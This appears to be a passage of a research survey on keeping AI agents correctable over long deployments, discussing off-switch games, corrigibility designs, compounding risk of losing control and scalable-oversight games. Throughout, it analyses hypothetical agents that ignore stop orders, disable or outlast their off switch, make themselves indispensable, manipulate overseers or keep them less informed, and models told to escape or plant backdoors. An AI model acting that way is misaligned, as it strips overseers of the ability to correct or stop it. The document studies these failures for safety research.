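Suppose *β* is 0.5, so that the engineer wrongly stops an update worth 1 about 12% of the time. If the agent's estimate of an update's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, it still defers, because the mean is below the limit of 4. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.25 and the agent acts alone, even though asking carries no penalty. It would then defer only to an engineer who wrongly stopped fewer than about one in 3,000 updates worth 1.

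The same limit determines whether the agent has a reason to obey an order to stop this update. The gain from waiting rather than acting equals the probability of a stop order times the average harm of the updates that the engineer stops. If the engineer's errors make those updates good on average, the gain is negative and the agent expects to do better by ignoring the order. A confident agent also stops asking questions when doing so has a downside.

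These results assume a particular kind of error, but in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) found that for any distribution of values and errors, the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. Disobedience can also benefit the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that when people make mistakes, an agent with a good model of their preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys.

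### Repeated decisions and costly answers

In a game with only one decision, the agent loses no future opportunities by shutting down. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, extended the game to 100 rounds and gave the agent two possible actions. Suppose the agent proposes one action and the person tells it to shut off. The agent learns that this action is harmful and abandons it, but the other action might be valuable, and 99 rounds remain in which to try it. So instead of shutting off, the agent does nothing for one round and then proposes the other action.

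Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action but keeps the agent on. A rational person would say "wait" if the other action were worth trying, so if she tells the agent to shut off instead, it can infer that nothing else is worth doing and has no reason to resist. The fix works only if people choose between the two answers as the agent assumes, which an engineer would not be doing if she shut it off in alarm without considering what else it might do.

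Over many rounds, people also have to judge long plans, which they are more likely to get wrong. Freedman and Gleave suggest that the agent could ask about small steps instead. A commenter on their post objects that small steps are not always safe to judge. For example, a person approving each bit that an agent sends over the internet would not understand what the bits do together. The commenter also argues that human mistakes are mostly harmless if the agent knows how people make them, and that the serious problem is an agent with a wrong model of human error.

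Asking about small steps also takes a lot of time, because the number of questions grows with the length of the deployment. If the maintenance agent makes two hundred changes a day and the engineer spends five minutes on each, she needs almost 17 hours to review one day's changes. Asking about smaller steps is meant to reduce human error, but it takes more of her time, and Freedman and Gleave expect an agent that balances these two problems to act without asking at least sometimes.

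They see some reason for optimism in how these agents fail. Most pause, gather information or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the action a person has just rejected. This is better than open resistance, but an agent that stays on after an order to shut down has still reduced the company's power to intervene.

### When the agent and the overseer know different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that an agent can have a reason to act alone even if the person is perfectly rational and asking takes no time or effort.

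In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the agent knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Part of the benefit is that when the agent asks, the person now knows the code is modern. If the agent could tell her which code it has every time, it could always defer, and she could make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2.

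An agent that can report everything it knows can therefore always leave the decision to the person. But partial improvements can make the agent defer less. Garber and colleagues give examples in which the agent asks less often because the person has become better informed or the agent less informed. They also construct cases in which adding one message to those the agent can send changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

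The person may also overlook what a question reveals about what the agent knows. Giving her more information can then make the result worse, so an agent could have a reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues say it is still unclear how often such cases arise in practice.

Their most important result for a long deployment is that an agent that knows everything the person knows never needs to ask. The maintenance agent reads the bug reports, logs and customer complaints, while the engineers mostly read its summaries. Over time, the engineers may know less and less that the agent doesn't, apart from their own preferences, which it is also learning.

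### Several agents

The maintenance agent may also work alongside other agents. Agrawal and colleagues show that two agents who would each defer on their own may both refuse to defer when they are together.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and the manager's *β* is 1. The limit for deferring is therefore 0.5, so either agent would defer if the other were off. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is worth 40% of campaign 1's value plus 60% of campaign 2's. The table gives agent 1's expected value, then agent 2's.

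| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 expects 0.39. It would expect 0.41 from acting while agent 2 waits, because the manager could then no longer choose to run only campaign 2. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Neither can then do better by changing only its own choice, although both would expect much more if both waited.

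The problem disappears if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, because a group of any size then defers exactly when each member would defer alone. A small departure from this condition can break the result. If an agent expects 0.4 from its own action and doing both actions adds 0.15, its expected contribution is 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5. Software updates often interact like this. For example, a change to the payment code may work only with a particular change to the database.

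Learning makes such failures more likely, because the limit *σ*²/(2*β*) shrinks as the agents become more certain. The advertising agents were already close to that limit, though Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for many other ways of combining values. Their agents have fixed beliefs, choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Communication might help agents agree to wait, but it could also let them mislead one another.

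### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study when an agent acting over many steps should seek oversight. At each step, an existing AI system, which they leave unchanged, proposes an action. An added layer that can learn then chooses between "play" (go ahead) and "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses between "trust" and "oversee".

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
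|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | proposed action goes ahead | proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | proposed action goes ahead | human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

Overman and Bayati's results assume that the human can intervene only if the agent asks. They chose this assumption to study what would make an agent accept oversight when nobody can force it to.

Their main condition is that the game is a potential game. In such a game, there is a shared function *Φ* of both players' policies, and when only one player changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as *Φ*. Each player's value is therefore *Φ* plus a private term that depends only on the other player's policy. A further assumption, called "ask-burden", is that the human's private term never falls when the agent switches from asking to playing. This rules out a human who benefits from the questions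 themselves.

Under Theorem 1, if the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the human does not lose. The human's policy stays the same, so the agent's private term does not change and the agent's gain must come from a rise in *Φ*. The human's value includes the same rise, and by the ask-burden assumption the human's private term does not fall.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use one with a penalty for each unsafe action, each question and each act of oversight. Theorem 1 is then trivial, because anything good for the agent is equally good for the human. In practice, it is hard to build an agent that has this reward. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most *κ* per step, the human may lose up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight on the next step relative to the current one.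 This limit is 400*κ* when *γ* is 0.99, and it grows without bound as *γ* approaches 1. A *γ* near 1 is how one would represent caring about the distant future.

Theorem 2 applies when the players share this reward and some pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action. A safe pair is stable if no other safe pair has a lower oversight cost, because neither player can then lower the cost by changing policy alone without making the pair unsafe.

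But learning may not lead to this pair. If the human always trusts, asking lowers the agent's payoff and changes nothing, so the agent should always play. If the agent always plays, overseeing lowers the human's payoff and changes nothing, so the human should always trust. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, however large the penalty for unsafe actions. So although Overman and Bayati guarantee that separate learning approaches a stable outcome, that outcome may be unsafe.

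In their experiments, the players learned to coordinate. In one experiment, a system had learned an efficient route through a 10-by-12 grid before the researchers put lava across the route in three places. When the agent asked and the human oversaw, the human, who didn't know where the goal was, chose a random move that avoided the lava. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the rate of intervention fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

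The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handles tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks it to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Over ten runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the agent asked 3.9% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 2.7% of the time.

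These results show that two learners can find a sensible division of work when they have clear rewards and a chance to practise, but they are weaker evidence about a deployment. The players learned when to ask by being penalised for unsafe actions in simulation, and a company may not be able to tolerate such mistakes in a real deployment. The scenarios also had only two or three decision points on average, and no real person took part.

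### A human who is asked too often

*The Oversight Game* warns in its plain-language summary that people stop giving useful answers if an AI system asks too often, but its model represents this only as a fixed penalty per question. In the grid experiment, a question and an act of oversight carry penalties of 0.1 each and a violation carries a penalty of 50, so oversight of a single decision is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.4% chance of preventing a violation. Both this threshold and the quality of the human's corrections are the same for the first question of the day and the two-hundredth.

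Real supervisors tire, so asking a question can also make their later answers worse. An agent trained with a fixed penalty for each question would ignore this effect and ask too many questions about minor risks. If the engineer responded by approving everything without reading it, she would in effect be choosing "trust" every time. An agent that was still learning would then find that its questions no longer changed anything, which would give it a reason to stop asking.

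## Agents designed to stay correctable over many steps

The agent in the off-switch game defers because it is unsure what people want, and it can lose that reason as it learns. Other researchers have tried to design agents that accept correction no matter how much the agents know.

### Five conditions for a corrigible agent

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out what they wanted from such an agent. In Nayebi's paraphrase, there are five conditions:

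- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not stop people from pressing the button.
- It does not try to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- Any agents it creates, including its successors, also respect shutdown commands.
- As long as nobody shuts it down, it pursues its normal goal.

An agent that only maximises reward will usually break some of these. Suppose the maintenance agent earns one point for every day it runs and values each day at 99% of the day before. Its future is worth 100 points, and shutdown is worth nothing. If it estimates a 10% chance that an engineer will press the button today, disabling the button is worth about 10 points to it. If its developers make the reward negative instead, the agent has a reason to press the button itself.

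One proposed fix, utility indifference, gives the agent as much utility on shutdown as it would have expected from continuing to run, so it gains nothing by preventing shutdown. But *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) explains that the agent also has no reason to maintain equipment used only during shutdown, to make sure people give it the right instruction, or to avoid creating helpers that ignore shutdown. Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent to repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, which matters more the longer the agent runs.

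Nayebi argues that no single reward function can meet all five conditions in every environment that has an off action, catastrophes that the function scores as good, and an action that permanently replaces the agent's reward with a much larger constant. A particular reward function might still meet all five in an environment without such catastrophes or the reward-replacing action.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

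Carey and Everitt define a property called shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- *Obedience*: if the human asks for shutdown, the agent and all its helpers shut down.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect letting the agent continue to be worse than stopping it.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave people worse off than some neutral level.

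Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with this property does not harm the human on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution guarantees that always stopping is no worse than neutral.

An agent that lacks caution could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant human would then have no reason to stop it. The maintenance agent might meet the caution requirement in its first year but no longer meet it in its fifth, once the engineers who could run the software without it have left.

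The engineer has to be vigilant, although the definition requires the agent's behaviour to ensure that she is. The agent can help by not deceiving or threatening her, but she still has to pay attention and judge the odds correctly. Carey and Everitt call shutdown instructability "a joint property of the agent and human", so if a new engineer takes over, the company has to establish it again even if the agent has not changed. An engineer can be vigilant with very little information by always asking for shutdown, but the agent would then do no work. To ask less often and remain vigilant, she needs to know more about what the agent is going to do.

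Carey and Everitt's model contains a single shutdown request. They suggest treating a longer deployment as a series of such problems, one at each moment, where anything the agent has done so far may have influenced the human. The human then has to be vigilant at every moment, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that constant supervision may be impractical.

They also consider an agent that shuts down when it should without needing the right instruction. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she values and does the opposite of what she said. It shuts down in the right cases, but the user has no control over it and could not correct it if it misjudged her values.

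### Nayebi's five objectives

Nayebi's design gives the agent five separate objectives and weights them so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of safety. The example weights in the table satisfy his conditions when the task is worth between −1 and 1 and any breach of caution incurs the full penalty.

| Objective | How the agent scores | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 7 |
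| Switch access | loses up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Caution | loses up to 1 for changing how achievable a range of other goals are | 3 |
| Task | the value of the result | 1 |

If the agent acts without waiting, its deference score falls from 7 to −7, a loss of 14 points. The most it could gain elsewhere is 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for caution and 2 for the task, or 13 in total, so it always does better by waiting. Nayebi's Theorem 1 shows that in a single round, the best policy is always to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and minimize side effects, and only then to do the task as well as possible.

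This solves the problem of the agent that learns too much. The agent scores points for waiting for the human's answer, whether or not that answer is useful, so the result holds regardless of what the agent knows or how often the human makes mistakes.

The drawback is that the agent asks about everything, so the engineer who reviews the maintenance agent's two hundred changes a day would have to approve every one. The theorem also does not guarantee that her approvals are sound. Nayebi illustrates this with an overseer who always approves an action worth −2 when shutting down would be worth −1. The agent meets every condition the theorem covers and still does harm. To prove that his agent benefits people, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution as Carey and Everitt define them.

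The switch-access score penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Taken literally, this includes improvements. If the stop command has failed because a certificate expired, the agent loses points for renewing the certificate, even with approval. Nayebi intends the score to preserve access to the switch rather than increase it, but Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that repairs its own stop button.

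An early version of the paper suggested ways to compute each score for current language models, such as using the probability of a "stop" token to score deference. The version published in February 2026 instead says the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

### How the guarantee depends on the number of rounds

Nayebi extends the design to *T* rounds, in which the agent maximises the sum of its weighted scores and multiplies each round's score by a discount factor *γ* relative to the round before. Theorem 3 limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step:

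Pr(failure) ≤ *ε* · *C* · (1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*² + … + 1/*γ*^(*T*−1))

Here *ε* combines the errors in the agent's learned scores and in its planning, and *C* depends on the safety margins, which measure how far each safety objective outweighs everything below it. If the agent makes no errors, the limit is zero however many rounds there are, but with any error it grows exponentially with *T*.

The growth comes from measuring the planning error over the whole discounted sum. If *γ* is 1/11, the fifth round counts for only 1/14,641 as much as the first. An agent could behave terribly in that round and still come very close to the best possible total, so a small overall error is weak evidence of good behavior in later rounds.

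Nayebi's theorem doesn't allow a discount factor *γ* near 1, which would avoid much of this growth. Each safety margin has to exceed *ε*₀ = 2*B*_max*γ*/(1 − *γ*), where *B*_max is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the task's largest possible value. This stops the agent from giving up safety now for a higher score later.

The following calculation, which is not in Nayebi's paper, shows how strict the requirement is. The weight on caution must exceed *ε*₀, because the margin for caution is smaller than that weight. The weights on truthfulness and switch access are larger than the weight on caution, so they also exceed *ε*₀. The margin for deference requires a weight on deference of more than 2*ε*₀. *B*_max is therefore larger than 5*ε*₀, which is possible only if *γ* is below 1/11. With the example weights above, *γ* would have to be below 1/41.

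In Nayebi's proof, the limit on *γ* is 1/3 in the most favourable case. He gets this by raising the weight on caution until its margin is large enough. But the three weights above it have to rise too, and all of them add to *B*_max. For larger discount factors, he proposes capping the rewards. If the same cap applies in every round, it also caps the safety margins, and the proof still holds only for *γ* below 1/2.

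The table shows how these limits affect the guarantee. Its second and third columns give the smallest value the factor in parentheses can approach, and the fourth shows how the limit would grow if developers could keep the error equally small in every round. The last column covers the control meter, Nayebi's measure of gradual loss of control.

| Rounds | Factor if *γ* is below 1/11 | Factor if *γ* is below 1/2 | Factor with a separate error limit each round | Limit on the chance that the meter reaches 1 |
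|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 16,105 | 31 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2.6 billion | 1,023 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | about 10¹⁰³ | about 10³⁰ | 100 | 0.995 |

If each change is a round, the maintenance agent goes through a hundred rounds in half a day. To get a useful guarantee for that half-day, even with *γ* close to 1/2, its developers would need an error smaller than about one part in 10³⁰. A limit above 1 provides no information about the risk, so it doesn't mean the agent is likely to fail.

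Theorem 3 is also meant to show that running the agent does more good than shutting it down at the start. Nayebi says this part applies when the lowest expected task value in a safe round is at least *B*, the highest value a task can have. That expected value must then equal *B*, and substituting *B* into his formula leaves no room for error. So this part of the theorem covers only a perfect agent whose every safe round is as valuable as possible.

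### The control meter

A company can lose control gradually through steps that each look harmless. Nayebi represents this with a control meter *L*, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when control is lost. Each action adds a risk *η*, which the designer sets and which is never negative, plus some random noise *ξ* that averages zero:

*L*ₜ₊₁ = min(1, *L*ₜ + *η* + *ξ*)

By Theorem 3, if the agent never lies, acts without approval or takes an irreversible step, the chance that the meter ever exceeds a level *λ* is at most exp(−*λ*²/(2*T*)). Since the meter cannot go above 1, even the most favourable choice, *λ* = 1, gives only the weak bounds in the table's last column. For any fixed *T*, the probability of losing control is "strictly bounded away from 1", as Nayebi writes, but the bound approaches 1 as the deployment continues.

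The proof treats the meter as a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. An action with a positive *η* raises the meter's expected value, so while the meter is well below 1, it is a supermartingale only if the agent never takes such an action. Nayebi gets this condition from his definition of corrigibility, which forbids any action that raises the expected loss of control above what doing nothing would produce. The proof therefore assumes that the agent never erodes control, although the meter was meant to measure gradual erosion.

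The agent's scores don't enforce this assumption either, because the meter is used only in the proof and doesn't affect them. Suppose the maintenance agent asks to move jobs to a supplier's server, one at a time, and each move adds 0.01 to the meter. If the engineer approves every request and no move is classified as irreversible, the expected loss of control is complete after a hundred moves, even though the agent has done nothing that counts as a failure under the theorem.

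The meter's starting value is also a problem, because a quantity that starts at 0, can never be negative and has an expected value that never rises must stay at 0. The meter can therefore move only if the noise takes it below zero, outside the range Nayebi gives it. The February 2026 version has the same definitions.

### Safety objectives as one-step tests

The design has also drawn the objection that, under strict priorities, an agent uncertain about the future could always look for some tiny improvement in its highest objective and might never get to the others. Nayebi has replied that the four safety objectives are not long-term goals. The agent satisfies deference in each round by waiting, and caution is measured by comparing the effect of one step with doing nothing. Only the task involves the distant future, and it has the lowest priority.

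If the agent works this way, developers can keep much of the multi-step guarantee. The agent has no reason to trade safety today for safety later, and developers can apply the single-round theorem to each round separately. As long as they keep the error equally small in every round, the upper limit on the chance of failure grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as in the table's fourth column. With the example weights and an error of 0.0001 in each round, the chance of failure over a hundred rounds would be at most about 2.3%.

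But this agent is more short-sighted than the one in Theorem 3, which maximises the discounted sum of all five objectives. The Theorem 3 agent earns points every time it waits, so if shutdown ends those points, it has a reason to stay on and keep waiting. Training an agent to consider only the present round for safety while planning far ahead for its task is a separate problem that the theorem does not solve.

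One-step tests also miss slow or delayed harm. If the agent schedules a job that will delete the shutdown credentials in thirty days, the switch still works just as well in the next step. A broader caution test might catch the job, but only if its designer thought to include the state of the switch in thirty days. Soares and colleagues' conditions apply to the whole deployment, so an agent can pass every one-step test and still fail to meet them.

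### Helpers and successors

An agent that obeys every stop command could still leave behind running agents that don't. Carey and Everitt therefore define shutdown to include every helper the agent has created. Nayebi requires every agent the original creates to be corrigible too, and guarantees this by having each one inherit the same five objectives and weights.

Ensuring that another agent is corrigible is simple if the maintenance agent starts a copy of itself. It is harder if the agent hires a supplier's agent to test a release, because the supplier sets that agent's objectives. And if the vendor replaces the underlying model, the old agent did not create its successor, so the old agent's good behaviour cannot ensure that the successor is corrigible. The vendor would have to train the objectives into the new model, which would introduce new errors.

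*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to an agent that maximises utility. Holtman proves that the layer works as intended in a large class of non-hostile environments, and his agents have an incentive to protect its key parts. This incentive could help in a long deployment, where an agent might otherwise let the layer decay. Holtman acknowledges that hostile forces could still break the layer and that making such failures less severe remains an open problem.

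### Goals that accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a way to modify almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The agent predicts how much reward each action would earn if it could refuse all updates without penalty, then chooses actions by that prediction. Blocking an update gains it nothing, because it already predicts reward as if no update will happen. Suppose the maintenance agent is choosing between two bug fixes, one of which would also lock the engineers out of its settings. The lockout doesn't raise that fix's predicted reward, so it gives the agent no reason to choose that fix.

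The agent has to pursue this target myopically, as the safety objectives in Nayebi's design seem to require. The paper reports that agents with transformed goals accepted shutdown and goal changes in simple navigation puzzles, and that language models did so in coding tasks, while still performing well when no update came. But the researchers gave the language models the new goal only in a prompt, so the test shows that models can follow such a goal when told to, but gives less evidence about whether training would make it last.

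In a forum post behind the paper *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, the author worries that developers will make future models more goal-directed to improve their performance. He or she argues that the transformed rewards would reinforce corrigible behaviour whether or not a model is goal-directed.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a more unusual proposal to give the agent the main goal of being turned off. Such an agent would not resist shutdown, but it would violate Soares and colleagues' condition that an agent should not seek its own shutdown. The maintenance agent would have a reason to break the payment system if that would get the engineers to turn it off. The company would have to make useful work the easiest way for the agent to reach shutdown, which is awkward if the work has no end.

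Some researchers hope that developers won't need to get corrigibility exactly right, because a nearly corrigible agent might point out its remaining flaws and help people fix them, becoming more corrigible over time. In a long deployment, errors would then shrink instead of building up. This depends on the agent recognising its flaws as flaws and on people having time to act on its reports. If an agent makes millions of decisions, people might not have time to correct most of its mistakes, even if it reports every decision honestly.

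## How the risk of losing control adds up over time

Any practical arrangement has some chance of failing, so the company may have to settle for keeping the risk below some limit. That risk depends on the hazard, which is the chance that the company loses its power to intervene during a given period if it still had that power at the start.

### Multiplying the hazards

To keep the power for *n* periods, the company has to get through every one of them. If the hazards are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, its chance of doing so is

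*S*(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

With a constant hazard of 0.1% a day, the company has a 69% chance of still having the power after one year and a 2.6% chance after ten. The chance halves every 693 days. With a smaller constant hazard, the chance still falls toward zero, but more slowly.

A falling hazard can give a very different result. If the hazard is 10% in the first year and halves every year, the company's chance of still having the power is 90% after one year and 85.5% after two, and it levels off at about 81%. The company could then run the agent forever with about a 19% risk of ever losing the power, and more than half of that risk comes in the first year.

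As long as every hazard is below 1, the chance of keeping control forever is above zero exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. If the sum is infinite, the chance is zero, because 1 − *h* is never more than e^(−*h*), so *S*(*n*) is at most e^(−(*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the hazards from some period onwards add up to less than one half. The chance of losing control in any of those periods is at most the sum of their hazards, so if the company reaches them, it has at least a 50% chance of keeping control through them all. It has some chance of reaching them, because only finitely many periods come before them and each has a hazard below 1.

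It is not enough for the hazard to fall towards zero, because it also has to fall fast enough.

| Hazard in year *n* | Chance of lasting 10 years | 100 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 10% divided by *n* | 74% | 59% | 0 |
| 10% divided by *n*² | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| 10%, halving every year | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A clean record can't show that the daily hazards have a finite sum. If the hazard is constant and the company has gone *n* days without losing control, it can be 95% confident only that the daily hazard is below about 3/*n*. That limit falls as the record grows, but its sum over all days is infinite. Someone who starts by considering every constant yearly hazard equally likely should give a system that has lasted ten years only about a 52% chance of lasting another ten. To be more confident, the company needs to know something about why the hazard is low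 or falling.

### Dependence and repair

The formula holds even if what happens in one period affects the next, because each hazard is conditional on the company having kept the power so far. People go wrong when they measure the hazard once and assume it stays the same.

Suppose half of all agents of some type can never defeat their off switch, the other half have a hazard of 0.2% a day, and the company doesn't know which kind it has. The hazard on the first day is 0.1%, as in the earlier example, but the chance of lasting ten years is about 50% instead of 2.6%. The longer an agent goes without defeating its switch, the more likely it is to be one that can't, so the hazard falls over time even though no agent has become safer. If the vendor replaces the model, the hazard returns to 0.1%.

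Dependence between failures can also increase the risk. If the company has two ways of stopping the agent that fail independently, each on 1% of days, both will fail on only 0.01% of days. But if both need the same login server, they may fail together on nearly 1% of days.

Being able to repair the stop command matters even more. Suppose it breaks with a probability of 0.1% a day, and engineers have a 50% chance of fixing it each day it is broken. The company then has a working stop command 99.8% of the time, though it should expect about 36 lapses in a century. The chance of going ten years without a lapse is still 2.6%.

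If the company can tolerate lapses of up to a week, only 1 lapse in 128 lasts too long. The company then has a 97% chance of getting through ten years without missing its deadline, and a 75% chance of getting through a century. These chances are far better, but they still approach zero over time unless lapses become rarer or repairs more reliable.

### Paying for a falling hazard

The company could limit the total risk by setting a lifetime budget and using less of it each time. For example, it could allow a total risk of 5% and assign half of what remains to each new version of the agent. *SGM* (2025), which describes a statistical gate for systems that modify themselves, uses a lifetime error budget and warns that restarting it without a separate argument loses the lifetime guarantee. If the company restarted its budget at 1% every year, the yearly risk would stay constant, and its chance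 of keeping control would fall to one half after 69 years. The guarantee in *SGM* is also narrower than the company needs, since it limits the risk of accepting changes that fail to improve a chosen target but does not limit catastrophic losses.

A shrinking budget makes the gate stricter, so it rejects more safe changes as well as more unsafe ones. The gate scores each proposed change and accepts it if the score looks safe, but some safe and unsafe changes have similar scores. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) calculates the effect when the two sets of scores follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. A gate that lets through 1% of unsafe changes can then accept about 9% of safe ones, while a gate that lets through 0.01% of unsafe changes can accept about 0.3% of safe ones.

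Such a gate would accept at most about 87 improvements over a million proposals if its false acceptance rates added up to 1, even if every proposal were safe. Scrivens also proves that if the false acceptance rate falls in proportion to 1/*n*^*p*, with *p* above 1, the expected number of accepted improvements stays finite however long the system runs. This result does not apply to some schedules that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*).

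A gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe does not face the same trade-off. In Scrivens's comparison, it accepts about 500,000 of the million. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, such a gate accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones. This result holds only if an estimated limit on how strongly a change can affect the system was correct.

Scrivens's condition on the gate is stricter than necessary. The hazard is the chance that a proposed change is unsafe multiplied by the chance that the gate accepts it, so the hazards can also have a finite sum if unsafe proposals become rare enough. Scrivens also says at one point that the condition makes the system "almost surely safe", but it only makes the chance of permanent safety greater than zero.

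### Overseeing a more capable agent

Whether the hazard falls or rises depends partly on the capability gap, the difference in relevant ability between the agent and its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how this gap affects oversight by having language models play games in which one player, the Guard, tries to maintain oversight and the other, Houdini, tries to defeat it.

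Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. In each game, a model had one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The researchers compared these scores with the model's general score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model played as well as possible.

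They then used the fitted lines to estimate how well a scheme called nested scalable oversight would work. People start with a trusted model and have it oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target model. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, as with survival over time.

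Splitting oversight into more steps makes each step easier but adds chances to fail. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, both roles improve by one point for each point of general ability, and the target is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. Overseeing the target directly has a 50% chance of success. With one model in between, the Guard is 200 points ahead at each step and has a 76% chance of winning it, which gives a 58% chance of winning both steps. With three steps, the chance of winning them all falls to 56%.

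The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 general Elo points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | As general ability rises | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify a player with a hidden role | both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden flaw in a program | both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
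| Wargames | stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis barely | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The success rates fall further as the gap grows. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis wrote more flaws that worked, but not subtler ones, so their advantage there may not come from better deception.

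These numbers are extrapolations, because nobody ran the nested scheme. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so a gap of 400 points is outside the data. Engels and colleagues also told the Houdinis to misbehave. They treated the steps as independent, although one corrupted overseer could affect every later step. The games show that the effect of a capability gap varies greatly with the task, but they can't be used to estimate the maintenance agent's hazard.

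### From one round to many

In a discussion of future work, Engels and colleagues suppose that nested oversight has to succeed again at regular intervals *τ*, that each round fails with the same probability *p*, and that any failure is permanent. The chance of still being in control at time *t* is then (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*), which is the constant-hazard formula. They define the "control half life" as the time it takes for this chance to fall to one half. If *p* is 10%, the half life is between six and seven rounds. People could lengthen it by lowering *p* or leaving more time between rounds. Engels and colleagues did not measure how control changes over time.

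Control decays exponentially in this calculation because *p* never changes. The Elo formula shows how fast an overseer would have to improve to do better. Suppose the agent tries to defeat oversight once a year and needs to succeed only once. An overseer with a 382-point lead has a hazard of 10%. If the lead stays the same, the hazard stays at 10% and the overseer will eventually lose. To roughly halve the hazard each year, the lead would have to grow by about 120 points a year. For the hazard to fall roughly like 10% divided by *n*², the lead would have to grow by about 240 points each time the age of the deployment doubled.

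In the angel game, a devil who is fast enough wins at a constant speed. But a lead in Elo points has to keep growing, because even a much weaker player sometimes wins. An overseer could avoid needing a growing lead by having a defence that never fails, such as a gateway the agent cannot bypass, but Elo scores cannot represent a zero chance of losing.

### Newer models

The models in these games are now old. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, and their highest-rated model was a version of GPT-4o. Researchers have since mostly studied what helps a weak overseer, rather than how quickly oversight weakens as the capability gap grows.

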